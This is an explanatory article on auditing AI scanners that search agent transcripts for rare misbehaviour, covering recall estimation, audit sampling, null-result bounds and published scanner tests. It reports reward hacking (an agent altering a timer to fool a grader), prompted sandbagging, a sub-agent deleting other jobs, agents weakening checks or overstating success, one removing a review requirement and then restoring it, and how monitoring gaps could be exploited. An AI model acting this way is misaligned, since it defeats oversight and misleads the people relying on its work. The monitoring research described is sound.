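The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the triage process covered in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The first stage did very well in tests. The second cut false positives about 185-fold but, in two cases, lost most of the true positives. At the end of the process, researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

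If a second stage like that passed 40% of the true cases in the worked example and one in 185 of the benign transcripts, people would read about 45 transcripts and confirm 32 cases. That is half as many cases with about a sixth of the reading. A team that can read only 50 transcripts a week may have to accept this, but it should report how many cases the filter loses. Zvi thinks random losses would be tolerable, because a model that misbehaves often would still be caught eventually. He is more worried that the losses follow a pattern, which a model could learn to exploit.

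Low coverage can matter more than either stage. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic checks a quarter of potentially impactful tool calls from its common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Even a perfect scanner would find one in 500 cases in the second group. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored started an agent on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted many other jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing.

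### Keeping time for unflagged transcripts

An evaluator with 100 hours can read about 300 transcripts at twenty minutes each. In the worked example, the flagged ones take 86 hours, which leaves time for an audit sample of 42. The evaluator should set the audit hours aside first, because lowering the threshold can produce enough flags to fill any amount of time. Flagged transcripts are far more likely to be true cases, but reading only those would show nothing about what the scanners miss. If some flags go unread as a result, the report should give their number.

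The chance of finding a missed case depends heavily on where the audit sample comes from. Stage two rejected about 1,725 transcripts, of which 17, or one in 101, were true cases. Stage one rejected about 93,000, of which about one in 9,800 was a true case. Readers would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one miss if all 42 audit transcripts came from stage two's rejects, but only about a 1% chance if they came from everything the scanners rejected.

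Even so, some of the sample should come from the transcripts rejected at stage one, which have not been checked again. The evaluator should sample the two groups separately and record how many transcripts each contained, because those figures are needed to estimate the total number of misses. It also helps to mix the audit transcripts with the flagged ones and hide which are which, because readers may be less careful with a transcript if they know a scanner did not flag it.

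Random reading also covers places that the designers thought were safe. Anthropic's monitoring skips steps in which the model calls no tools, on the theory that such steps can't do harm. Zvi objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade the user, and argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of being checked. He also wants the monitors to flag anything they can't explain, even if it matches no known kind of misbehaviour.

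### Anthropic's review of contractor conversations

In 2026, Anthropic had to search contractors' conversations for any in which its models had helped with biological weapons, which would be very rare and very serious. The contractors work for outside vendors and are employed to talk to the models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block such help did not run on this traffic, which amounted to about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic had to go back to the stored transcripts.

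Anthropic described the search in its August risk report, and the fullest account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 scanned every message the human users had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers out of a model. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

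Sorting the flags by origin left far less to read, and the innocent explanation is probably right for most of the 757 internal transcripts. The red-teaming label is a weaker reason to skip a transcript. In a footnote reported by The Next Web, Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's questions would look like everyone else's on the team. If the 30 transcripts people read came from the 378 flagged ones, a single malicious conversation among the 378 had about an 8% chance of being read.

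The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading unflagged conversations, or say whether the 30 red-teaming transcripts were flagged. rud.is mentions only the other 62 transcripts. On this evidence, the review had no audit sample from ordinary contractor traffic, and neither account gives a recall figure for the Sonnet 5 scan. The finding of no clearly concerning misuse therefore depends on 92 transcripts and on trusting a scanner that flagged about one transcript per 110,000 exchanges.

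That is a very strict filter for a search in which one miss could be serious. Staff could have read a few hundred randomly chosen conversations, since most were short, but this would have revealed only fairly common misses. They would probably have learned more by lowering the threshold and reading the conversations that Sonnet 5 had rated somewhat suspicious but not high risk.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. This is a fair reason not to worry about any one short conversation, but contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each over the eleven months, and someone could have spread a project over many short conversations, none of which looked high risk.

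To check for that, Anthropic would have had to rank people as well as transcripts. It already had a suitable method, which it calls hierarchical summarisation and developed to monitor how people used Claude to operate computers. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries to describe broader patterns of use. Anthropic could have applied this to each contractor's history and ranked the 50,000 people by level of concern. Staff could then have read everything written by the few dozen at the top.

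## Estimating how many cases were missed

People who read only the flagged transcripts can measure a scanner's precision but not its recall. Suppose two scanners each flag 300 of 10,000 transcripts, and 180 of each scanner's flags are true cases. The first scanner missed another 10 cases and the second missed another 1,000, so their recall is about 95% and 15%. Someone reading only the flags would find 60% precision for both.

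Doctors have the same problem, because they rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal. If only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, the test appears to miss fewer cases than it really does, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls verification bias. In triage, the evaluator can correct for this by auditing a sample of the unflagged transcripts and allowing for how small a share of them the sample covers.

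### Weighting the audit sample

Suppose a scanner flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts. Reviewers read a random 100 of the flagged transcripts and confirm that 60 are true cases. They then read a random 200 of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts and find one true case. The scanner flagged 60 of the 61 true cases they found, so its recall appears to be 98%.

That figure is much too high. People read a third of the flagged transcripts but only about 2% of the unflagged ones, so the one miss they found represents many more in the transcripts nobody read.

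| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the group | 300 | 9,700 |
| Transcripts read | 100 | 200 |
| True cases found | 60 | 1 |
| Transcripts that each one read stands for | 3 | 48.5 |
| Estimated true cases in the group | 180 | 48.5 |

The estimated recall is 180 out of 228.5, or 79%. Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, because each transcript's weight is one divided by its probability of being read. In general,

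recall ≈ (N₁ × r₁/n₁) ÷ (N₁ × r₁/n₁ + N₀ × r₀/n₀)

where N is the size of a group, n is the number of transcripts read from it, r is the number of true cases among those, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the flagged and unflagged groups. The same weights correct the prevalence. About 20% of the 300 transcripts people read were true cases, but the weighted estimate for the whole set is 2.3%.

The correction can be large. Mohl and colleagues aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, then weighted each by the size of the group it came from. For one scanner, people confirmed 14 cases among the flagged transcripts and found 6 more among the unflagged ones. Recall was 70% before weighting and 25% after. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating a scanner on a balanced set, with similar numbers from each class. This is a sensible way to get enough examples of rare behaviour,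 but the evaluator then has to reweight the results before reporting recall.

Weighting only works if every transcript had a known chance of being read. If someone opens an unflagged transcript because the task name looked interesting, there is no way to know how many others it represents, so any case found that way should count as only one.

### How much one transcript can change

The 79% estimate is shaky because it depends on a single miss. If 0.5% of the unflagged transcripts are true cases, another random sample of 200 could easily have contained none or two.

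| Misses found in 200 | Estimated misses in 9,700 | Estimated recall | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 1 | 48.5 | 79% | 37% |
| 2 | 97 | 65% | 18% |
| 3 | 145.5 | 55% | 6% |

Finding one case in a sample of 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 2.75% for the true rate. Among the 9,700 unflagged transcripts, that is between 1 and 267 missed cases, so recall could range from roughly 40% to 99%. These bounds account only for uncertainty from the unflagged sample. Uncertainty about the flagged group adds little, since estimated recall would be 76% if precision were 50% instead of 60%, and 81% if it were 70%.

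Medical researchers have published figures with this weakness. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. Of the study's 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and no missed cases were found. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, in a heart disease study that found 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 would have changed the estimate by only three percentage points.

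The precision of the recall estimate depends mostly on how many misses the evaluator finds. If the 61 true cases in the invented example had come from a simple random sample of all 10,000 transcripts, they would have given an estimate of recall accurate to within about ten percentage points. But 60 of them came from the flagged group, so the evaluator has found only one miss. If 0.5% of the transcripts reviewed are misses, finding 30 would require reviewing about 6,000 transcripts, or 2,000 hours of work at twenty minutes each.

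Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in legal cases, where lawyers search millions of documents and need to know what share of the relevant ones they have found. Small samples of the rejected documents often contain nothing relevant, which makes recall look perfect. He points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search a perverse incentive to read fewer documents, because they are then less likely to find a miss.

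Webber also found that the usual textbook formula for a confidence interval works badly when misses are rare. For one search from a 2009 competition, it gave an upper limit of 107% recall. He recommends a Bayesian method instead. The evaluator starts with a weak assumption about each group, equivalent to having already seen half a true case and half a benign one, and updates it with the sample. A computer then draws many plausible totals for the two groups, calculates recall from each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the results. For the invented example, this gives a range of roughly 45% to 97%, which is slightly narrower but hardly more useful.

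He advises spending about 20% of the reading on the retrieved documents and 80% on the rest, which gave close to the narrowest interval in most of his tests. The split makes precision harder to estimate, but an evaluator who will read every flagged transcript anyway doesn't face that tradeoff.

Sampling some unflagged transcripts more heavily also helps, if the evaluator can guess where the misses are. Suppose 700 of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts scored just below the scanner's threshold. People read 100 of these and find 6 true cases, then read 100 of the other 9,000 and find none. This puts the estimated number of misses at 42 and recall at 81%, and removes most of the uncertainty about the 700. But finding none in 100 transcripts is still consistent with up to 270 misses among the 9,000. The scanner would have scored those cases as plainly innocent, and they may be the ones the evaluator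 most needs to know about.

### What "none found" supports

An evaluator who finds nothing can't conclude that nothing is there, but can put an upper limit on how common it is. Suppose a share p of all transcripts are true cases, and whoever checks them recognises a share s. A randomly chosen transcript then has a probability of p × s of producing a confirmed case. If the transcripts are independent, the probability that n of them produce none is

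(1 − p × s)^n

The 95% upper limit is the prevalence at which this probability falls to 5%. If the behaviour were any more common than that, finding nothing would have taken more than one-in-twenty luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p × s) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p × s is small, ln(1 − p × s) is very close to −p × s. So n × p × s ≈ 3, and the upper limit is

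p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

Mohl and colleagues estimated how many clean transcripts would rule out a flaw affecting 5% of a benchmark's runs. Assuming that human readers would recognise 80% of cases and scanners 50%, they arrived at about 75 transcripts for people and 120 for scanners. The formula gives the same answer, since 3 ÷ (75 × 0.8) and 3 ÷ (120 × 0.5) both equal 5%. They also say that 199 transcripts at 50% recall, or 99 at perfect recall, would rule out a rate of 2.5%, but those numbers only rule out about 3%. Ruling out 2.5% would take about 239 and 119 transcripts, respectively.

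The assumed recall of 50% was meant to be cautious, but some of the scanners did worse when tested. A scanner with 25% recall would need 240 clean transcripts to rule out a rate above 5%. Ruling out rarer behaviour takes far more transcripts. For a rate of one in a thousand, a scanner with 80% recall would need 3,750 clean ones.

The same limit applies to an audit sample. Even if people had found no cases among the 200 unflagged transcripts and had overlooked none, up to 1.5% of the 9,700 (about 146 transcripts) could still be misses, and the scanner's recall could be as low as 55%. In a study of automatic scoring, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) correctly treated the scorer's recall as uncertain, instead of fixing it at 100%, even where the scorer had missed none of the known cases.

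The formula assumes that people check every flag before counting it. If a scanner raises false alarms and nobody reads them, it will almost never return an empty result, and the evaluator can't set a limit below the scanner's false-alarm rate.

### Runs that resemble one another

Agents often attempt the same task many times, and a flaw in the task may affect every attempt. Suppose an evaluator reads 120 transcripts, ten from each of 12 tasks, and finds no leaked answers. With perfect recall, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.5%. But if a leak would have shown up in all ten attempts or in none, the evaluator has in effect checked only 12 tasks, and as many as 22% of all tasks could have leaks.

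Related transcripts usually carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and intervals that ignore this are too narrow. Mohl and colleagues suggest that correlation could instead make their intervals too cautious, for instance when a benchmark generates its tasks from a template. That might be true if a fault in the template affected every task or none, because a few transcripts would then be enough to show whether the fault was present.

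One way to avoid the problem is to draw individual transcripts at random from the whole archive. The limit then holds for that archive no matter how similar the runs are, but it may not hold for new tasks or later runs.

When a clustered sample is unavoidable, the calculation can account for the clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared comments from different reviews of 82 scientific papers. Comments on the same paper are related, so the study repeatedly drew whole papers at random, with all their comments, and recalculated the result each time. An evaluator could do the same with tasks. This won't work if the original sample contains no cases, because every redrawn sample would also contain none. In that situation, the safest course is to count tasks instead of transcripts.

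### Recall borrowed from another setting

The limit also depends on s, which evaluators often take from an earlier test of the scanner. If that test was small, s is uncertain, and so is the limit. For example, a reader who recognised 8 of 10 known cases has an estimated recall of 80%, but the true recall could be as low as 44%. In that case, 75 clean transcripts would rule out only rates of 9% or more, instead of 5% or more.

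A larger test doesn't help if the new transcripts differ from the ones tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that an evaluator can reuse a judge's error rates across several models only if the judge makes the same errors on each of them. A newer model might describe its shortcuts in different words, or not mention them. The study of scientific reviews tested its judge, GPT-5.4, on 164 pairs of comments and applied the measured error rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the 164 did, and the study calls applying the rates to the larger set "a plausible but untested assumption".

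In the worst case, a check's recall, s, is close to zero and the formula gives no limit on the share of cases with defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations. Assuming perfect recall, one would conclude that at most 3% of the conversations had defects, but people who read them all confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could not have caught most of these because it rejected a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or failed a hard-coded check.

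Borrowed error rates cause a different problem when a scanner does raise flags and nobody reads them. Evaluators can try to work out the true prevalence from the flag rate, using the scanner's recall and its specificity, which is the share of benign transcripts that it correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

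prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

When a behaviour is rare, a small error in specificity can dominate the prevalence estimate. In the invented example, the flag rate is 3%, recall is 79% and specificity is about 98.8%, which gives the right prevalence of 2.3%. If the evaluator had instead borrowed a specificity of 96% from another benchmark, the corrected prevalence would have been −1.3%, which is impossible.

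This happens with real data too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to rates of invented film titles. It estimated specificity for films from only three human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* had 48 labelled examples for each of the two conditions it compared, and the corrected difference between them still ranged from −15 to +20 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval with any corrected figure, which would at least show this uncertainty. For rare behaviour, it is usually better to read the flags and an audit sample from the transcripts in question.

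### Sample sizes for other questions

Once an evaluator has found some cases, the next question is how common the behaviour is. Mohl and colleagues think that about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate this. With good readers, the estimate would be within five percentage points if the prevalence is under 10%, and within about eight if it is 40%. The number needed rises as readers overlook more cases. For one target level of precision, they calculate that 147 transcripts are needed at 95% recall, 177 at 80% and 292 at 50%.

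An estimate with an error of five percentage points is acceptable for a flaw that affects a third of a benchmark, but useless for one that occurs in one run in 500. At that rate, a sample of 200 transcripts will probably contain no cases.

Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 verified cases for estimating recall. With that many, the lower limit would be about 78% if the scanner's true recall is 85%, and the estimate would be within ten points if true recall is 50%. These figures assume the 100 cases are representative. If people found nearly all of them by reading flagged transcripts, the estimate again depends on a few heavily weighted misses. Mohl and colleagues read 742 test transcripts, many chosen because a scanner had flagged them, and still found fewer than 100 verified cases.

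Lawyers have often estimated recall from far fewer relevant documents than they realised. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises consultants who recommend samples of 385 or 2,400 documents. A random sample of 385 estimates the prevalence of relevant documents to within five percentage points. But an estimate of recall depends only on the relevant documents in the sample, and if 1% of the collection is relevant, a sample of 385 will contain about four. A sample of 2,400 will contain about 24, which may be enough to detect a disastrous search but is too few to confirm that a search worked well.

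Dubois and colleagues used a quarter of their transcripts as a validation set, but they list the right size as an open question. A fixed share was reasonable for refusals, which were fairly common in their data. If the behaviour is rare, a quarter of a small archive might contain no cases, and a quarter of a large archive could be far more than anyone needs or can read.

### Planted cases

Collecting 50 natural cases of a behaviour that occurs in one in a thousand transcripts would mean reading about 50,000 transcripts, so evaluators can make artificial cases instead. If they mix 50 of these into a set of transcripts and the scanner flags them all, its recall on cases of that kind is probably at least 94%, because the upper limit on its miss rate is 3 ÷ 50, by the same reasoning as before.

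It is hard to make cases that resemble natural ones, as Mohl and colleagues found when they tried to create examples of agents using leaked answers. In one version, they put the correct solution in the agent's system prompt, told the agent not to reveal that it knew, and removed the system prompt from the transcript before scanning. All the agents had the answer, but the transcripts rarely made this clear. Many agents worked through the problem honestly anyway, and some failed.

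In a planted transcript, the agent may have the answer but never use it. A scanner that leaves that run unflagged may be right, but a test that counts every leaked answer as a true case would record a miss. So people have to read the planted transcripts too, to check that each one contains the behaviour.

In other versions, the researchers had agents announce that they had the answer, or told them to search the web for a solution. The scanners flagged almost all of these runs, but an agent trying to avoid detection is unlikely to announce what it is doing. High recall on these cases shows little about recall on subtle ones. Varying how openly the planted agents behave would show where recall starts to fall.

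Planted cases can also test the human readers. An evaluator could hide 20 in the audit sample and count how many the readers notice, which gives a rough estimate of s for them. The evaluator has to remove the planted cases before calculating prevalence.

### When human readers are wrong

All these calculations assume that the human verdict is correct. Human errors distort the recall estimate less if they are equally common among flagged and unflagged transcripts. If readers overlook a fifth of the true cases in each group, both totals in the invented example are too low by the same proportion, and estimated recall is still 79%.

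But readers are more likely to overlook cases in unflagged transcripts, where no scanner has pointed them to a passage. Suppose they recognise every true case in the flagged transcripts but only half of those in the unflagged ones. The one miss they found then implies about 97 among all the unflagged transcripts, and estimated recall falls to 65%. Readers can also overlook more cases in the audit sample if they skim it to save time but read flagged transcripts in full. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns about the medical equivalent, in which a test looks more accurate than it is because patients with a positive result get a better follow-up examination than the rest.

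The opposite mistake can matter as much. If the one apparent miss was really a benign transcript that the reader misjudged, the estimate falls from 48.5 misses to zero. A second person should check every apparent miss and reread some of the transcripts the first reader judged benign, because correcting only one kind of error would bias the estimate.

Readers who know the scanner's verdict tend to agree with it. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* compares them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people watching, and argues that there is no limit to the error this can cause. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the study acknowledges as a weakness. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the scanner's output from readers. The people who labelled Mohl and colleagues' test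 transcripts could see it, so that study's recall figures may be too high.

Showing reviewers the scanner's explanation could help them, because Mohl and colleagues say that their reviewers would have struggled to find some of the flaws without help. To keep the first judgment independent, evaluators could have reviewers read each transcript and record a verdict before seeing the explanation, then change the verdict if the explanation persuades them. Publishing both sets of verdicts would show how much the scanner influenced reviewers.

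### What a null result should disclose

A statement that reviewers found nothing concerning is impossible to check without the numbers behind it. At a minimum, a report should give:

- how many transcripts were in the searched set, where they came from, what the search left out, and how many the scanner failed to process
- the rubric, the scanner's model and prompt, and the threshold for a flag
- how many transcripts the scanner flagged, how many of those people read, and how many they confirmed
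- the size of each group in the audit sample, how many transcripts people read from it, how they chose them, and how many cases they found
- how many separate tasks or users the transcripts represent
- the recall assumed for scanners and readers, with the number and type of cases used to measure it
- whether readers could see the scanner's verdict, and how they settled disagreements
- the resulting upper limit, with the calculation

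Suppose a report covers 10,000 runs, of which the scanner flagged 40. People read all 40 and confirmed none. They also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs without seeing the scanner's verdict, and again found nothing. They recognised 16 of 20 planted cases, so their recall is about 80%. From the audit sample alone, the upper limit on the share of missed cases is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8), or 1.25%, which is about 125 runs.

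The limit could instead be calculated from the whole scan. If the scanner had 50% recall on another benchmark, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.075%, which is about eight runs. Using eight instead of 125 is justified only if the 50% recall also holds for these runs, and readers can judge that only if the report describes how the recall was measured.

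## How scanners have performed against human readers

Recall in published tests of scanners ranges from 17% to nearly 100%. The tests differ in what the scanner looked for, how common it was, and who decided which cases were real. An evaluator who uses a recall figure from one of them needs to know how that test worked.

### Four kinds of benchmark flaw

Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four flaws that can make a benchmark's scores misleading:

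- Leaked answers: the agent can find the solution, or enough of it to pass, without doing the task.
- Tool failures: the agent fails because a package is missing, a website is down or something else in the test environment is broken.
- Ambiguous answer formats: the task leaves out a requirement such as units or precision, so the grader may reject a correct answer.
- Guessable answers: the agent can pass by picking from a few plausible options.

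The finished scanners were tested on transcripts from five benchmarks covering coding, reproducing research, hacking and customer service. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned the transcripts with identical prompts, and people then reviewed 742 of the results. Each cell in the table gives recall, then precision, both weighted to correct for the oversampling of flagged transcripts in the human review.

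| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Flag from either | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 70% / 39% | 42% / 62% | 75% / 37% | 39% / 64% |
| Ambiguous formats | 25% / 37% | 45% / 31% | 61% / 30% | 15% / 40% |
| Guessable answers | 93% / 62% | 44% / 69% | 93% / 58% | 52% / 79% |
| Tool failures | 74% / 16% | 17% / 12% | 78% / 15% | 10% / 17% |

For the last column, the researchers averaged the two models' severity scores and rounded down, so a transcript usually needed some support from both models to count as flagged.

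Many of these figures are rough. The 74% for tool failures comes from only ten confirmed cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 100%. But some of the gaps are too wide to attribute to chance. On guessable answers, GPT-5.4's interval starts at 80%, well above the 64% where Sonnet 4.6's ends.

Both models performed worst on tool failures. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 17% of the transcripts with a real failure and 8% of those without one, which is barely better than flagging at random. GPT-5.4 found most of the real failures, but about five in six of its flags were wrong. Commands fail frequently in ordinary runs, and the transcript often doesn't show whether the benchmark's designers intended them to. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 often reported the intended setup work as a flaw, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated it as part of the task.

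In one customer service conversation, a simulated customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the agent replied with the order and tracking numbers. GPT-5.4 mistook this for a leak of privileged information and gave it the highest severity score, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer both gave it zero. The transcripts used to develop the scanners included no conversations of this kind.

The scanners found real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent must run three scripts and report the label of the orange line in the resulting graph. The agent opened the plotting script, where the label appears as plain text, and never ran the three scripts. Another CORE-Bench task accepts "blue" as the colour of a line but rejects "light blue". On benchmarks where the scanners raised few flags, people also rarely found flaws. On several others, the scanners flagged a large share of transcripts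 that people judged to be fine.

### What a second model added

Accepting a flag from either model helped most with ambiguous formats. Recall rose to 61%, from 45% for the better model alone, with almost no loss of precision, because the two models mostly found different cases. On guessable answers, adding Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4 increased false alarms without improving recall. Averaging the two models' scores raised precision a little for most flaws but lost many true cases.

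Mohl and colleagues write that combinations often performed better than either model alone. One way to check this is with F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect scanner and low if either precision or recall is low. On the test transcripts, a combination of models had a higher F1 than the better single model for only one flaw, ambiguous formats (0.40 against 0.37). An evaluator searching for rare cases may still want a combination's extra recall, since F1 weights precision and recall equally.

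Two models can also agree and both be wrong. The models gave the same verdict about leaked answers on 266 of the development transcripts. These transcripts contained 24 real cases, and both models missed 12 of them.

The development results poorly predicted some of the test results. Sonnet 4.6's recall for guessable answers was 98% on the development transcripts, where people had confirmed only ten cases, but 44% on the test transcripts. An evaluator who found no guessable answers in a new benchmark and assumed 98% recall would have calculated an upper limit on their frequency less than half the limit calculated with 44% recall.

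### Flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline

The scanners in Kirgis and colleagues' study had an easier job. On τ-Bench Airline, an agent deals with simulated customers while following an airline's policy. The researchers had results from 13 agents and wanted to know which of the 50 tasks were unfair. For each failed run, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the transcript, the policy and the answer key, along with a procedure to follow:

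1. Confirm that the benchmark had marked the run as a failure.
2. Check whether the agent had followed the policy.
3. Check whether it had done what the customer could reasonably be taken to want.
4. Look for a conflict between the answer key and the policy or database, or for instructions with several reasonable readings.
5. Report a flaw only if the agent had behaved properly and the conflict or ambiguity best explained the failure.

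The researchers found flaws in 25 tasks by hand. In nine, the answer key required something the policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking for a customer who didn't qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, including an upgrade tool that changed a ticket's price but not its cabin.

The benchmark's main score is the share of tasks that an agent solves on all five attempts. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents averaged less than 2% on the 25 flawed tasks, which made up half the benchmark.

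A team at Amazon had already audited the same benchmark, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their analysis. The table compares the Amazon team and the two models with Kirgis and colleagues' labels.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The models found more of the flawed tasks than the Amazon team did, but the labels behind this comparison may favor the models. The researchers checked the tasks by hand after running the models, so they may have been inclined to agree with the models' results. They also developed the rubric on runs from the same benchmark. Against the Amazon labels, which are more independent, recall was still 92% for GPT-5 and 100% for Sonnet 4.5.

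Some of the apparent false alarms may not have been mistakes. The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks. Amazon considered four tasks flawed that Kirgis and colleagues did not, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged all four. If a task counts as flawed when either team thought so, Sonnet 4.5's precision rises from 73% to 85%.

On 13 of the sound tasks, the researchers also used a model to count how often customers talked an agent into breaking the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. The precision and recall figures above do not cover this second scanner.

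### Refusals on Cybench

The highest score comes from the refusal scanner that Dubois and colleagues built for hacking exercises. They report an F1 of 0.998 on 400 transcripts for detecting whether the agent refused, and 99% accuracy in assigning one of the four refusal categories. It isn't clear which model produced these scores, because the paper describes GPT-5 as the validated scanner model but attributes the results to Claude Sonnet 4.

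If the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way, a score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts means that the scanner made only one mistake and correctly flagged at least 200 refusals, so refusals made up at least half of the test set. The test shows that a good model can recognise refusals when they are common, but it gives little idea of how many false alarms the model would raise among thousands of ordinary runs.

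The researcher building the scanner also labelled the transcripts, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective. That is reasonable when an agent writes "I can't help with this", but less convincing when it gives up and blames the test environment, a case the researchers had to reclassify afterwards.

### METR's collection of misbehaviour

METR had been using scanners in its evaluations without a good set of known cases to test them on, so it built a dataset called MALT. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models attempting software and research tasks, and focuses on reward hacking and sandbagging.

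Staff looked for reward hacking in existing runs by checking for suspicious scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and using some automated classification. People reviewed every case before it went into the dataset, which has 103 unprompted examples.

The same search turned up no serious sandbagging, so METR created examples by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse certain topics or stop short of an answer. Claude often revealed that it was following instructions, so another model edited its reasoning, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for example. There are 1,505 prompted runs of this general kind.

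The scanners read each transcript in pieces, with the opening messages repeated for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The best model, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

An evaluator also has to choose a threshold. METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on about 5% of benign runs during an evaluation. At that false-alarm rate, the best scanners caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, although few of the reward hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide.

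These figures probably overstate how well the scanners perform, because a reward hack could enter the dataset only if a suspicious score, a keyword, a model or a person had already flagged it. METR presumed 8,229 runs were benign without reviewing them, and it expects about 6% of those to be mislabelled. That would be nearly 500 runs, compared with about 170 confirmed cases of unprompted misbehaviour of any kind. Many of the 500 may be minor, but the search that supplied the test cases may well have missed more cases than it found.

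METR warns that the prompted examples in MALT are often obvious, and that good results on the dataset are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks. Its scanners also failed to flag a few obvious reward hacks that staff found by other means. In one run from the dataset, an agent asked to speed up some code instead altered the clock so that the grader would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0, and its output incorrectly stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

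### Searches that checked only the flags

Many large searches have no recall figure. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. They used Docent to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for six kinds of behaviour, such as breaking instructions and taking shortcuts. People then read a sample of the flagged transcripts, which measured precision but not recall.

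This hardly matters for some findings. The analysis showed that the worked examples in one τ-Bench agent's instructions included actual questions from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues needed only one confirmed case to throw out that agent's results.

Recall matters more for the reported percentages. On two benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in more than 60% of failed attempts. If every flag was correct but the scanner found only three quarters of the violations, the true rate would be above 80%. Uneven recall can also distort comparisons. Agents that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, but if the scanner detected corrections more reliably in successful runs, that would account for some of the difference.

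More recently, researchers searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that weakened checks on their own work or overstated their success. In the public part of the data, they found severe cases of each in just under 2% of sessions. In one of these sessions, an agent removed the review requirement on a shared codebase, merged its changes, then restored the requirement.

To avoid false alarms, these researchers tried their rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that the scanner had called severe, and rewrote the rubrics to fix mistakes. For every severe flag, a second model made the best case that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to uphold the flag. The researchers also compared the scanner's results with hand labels on a small set of transcripts.

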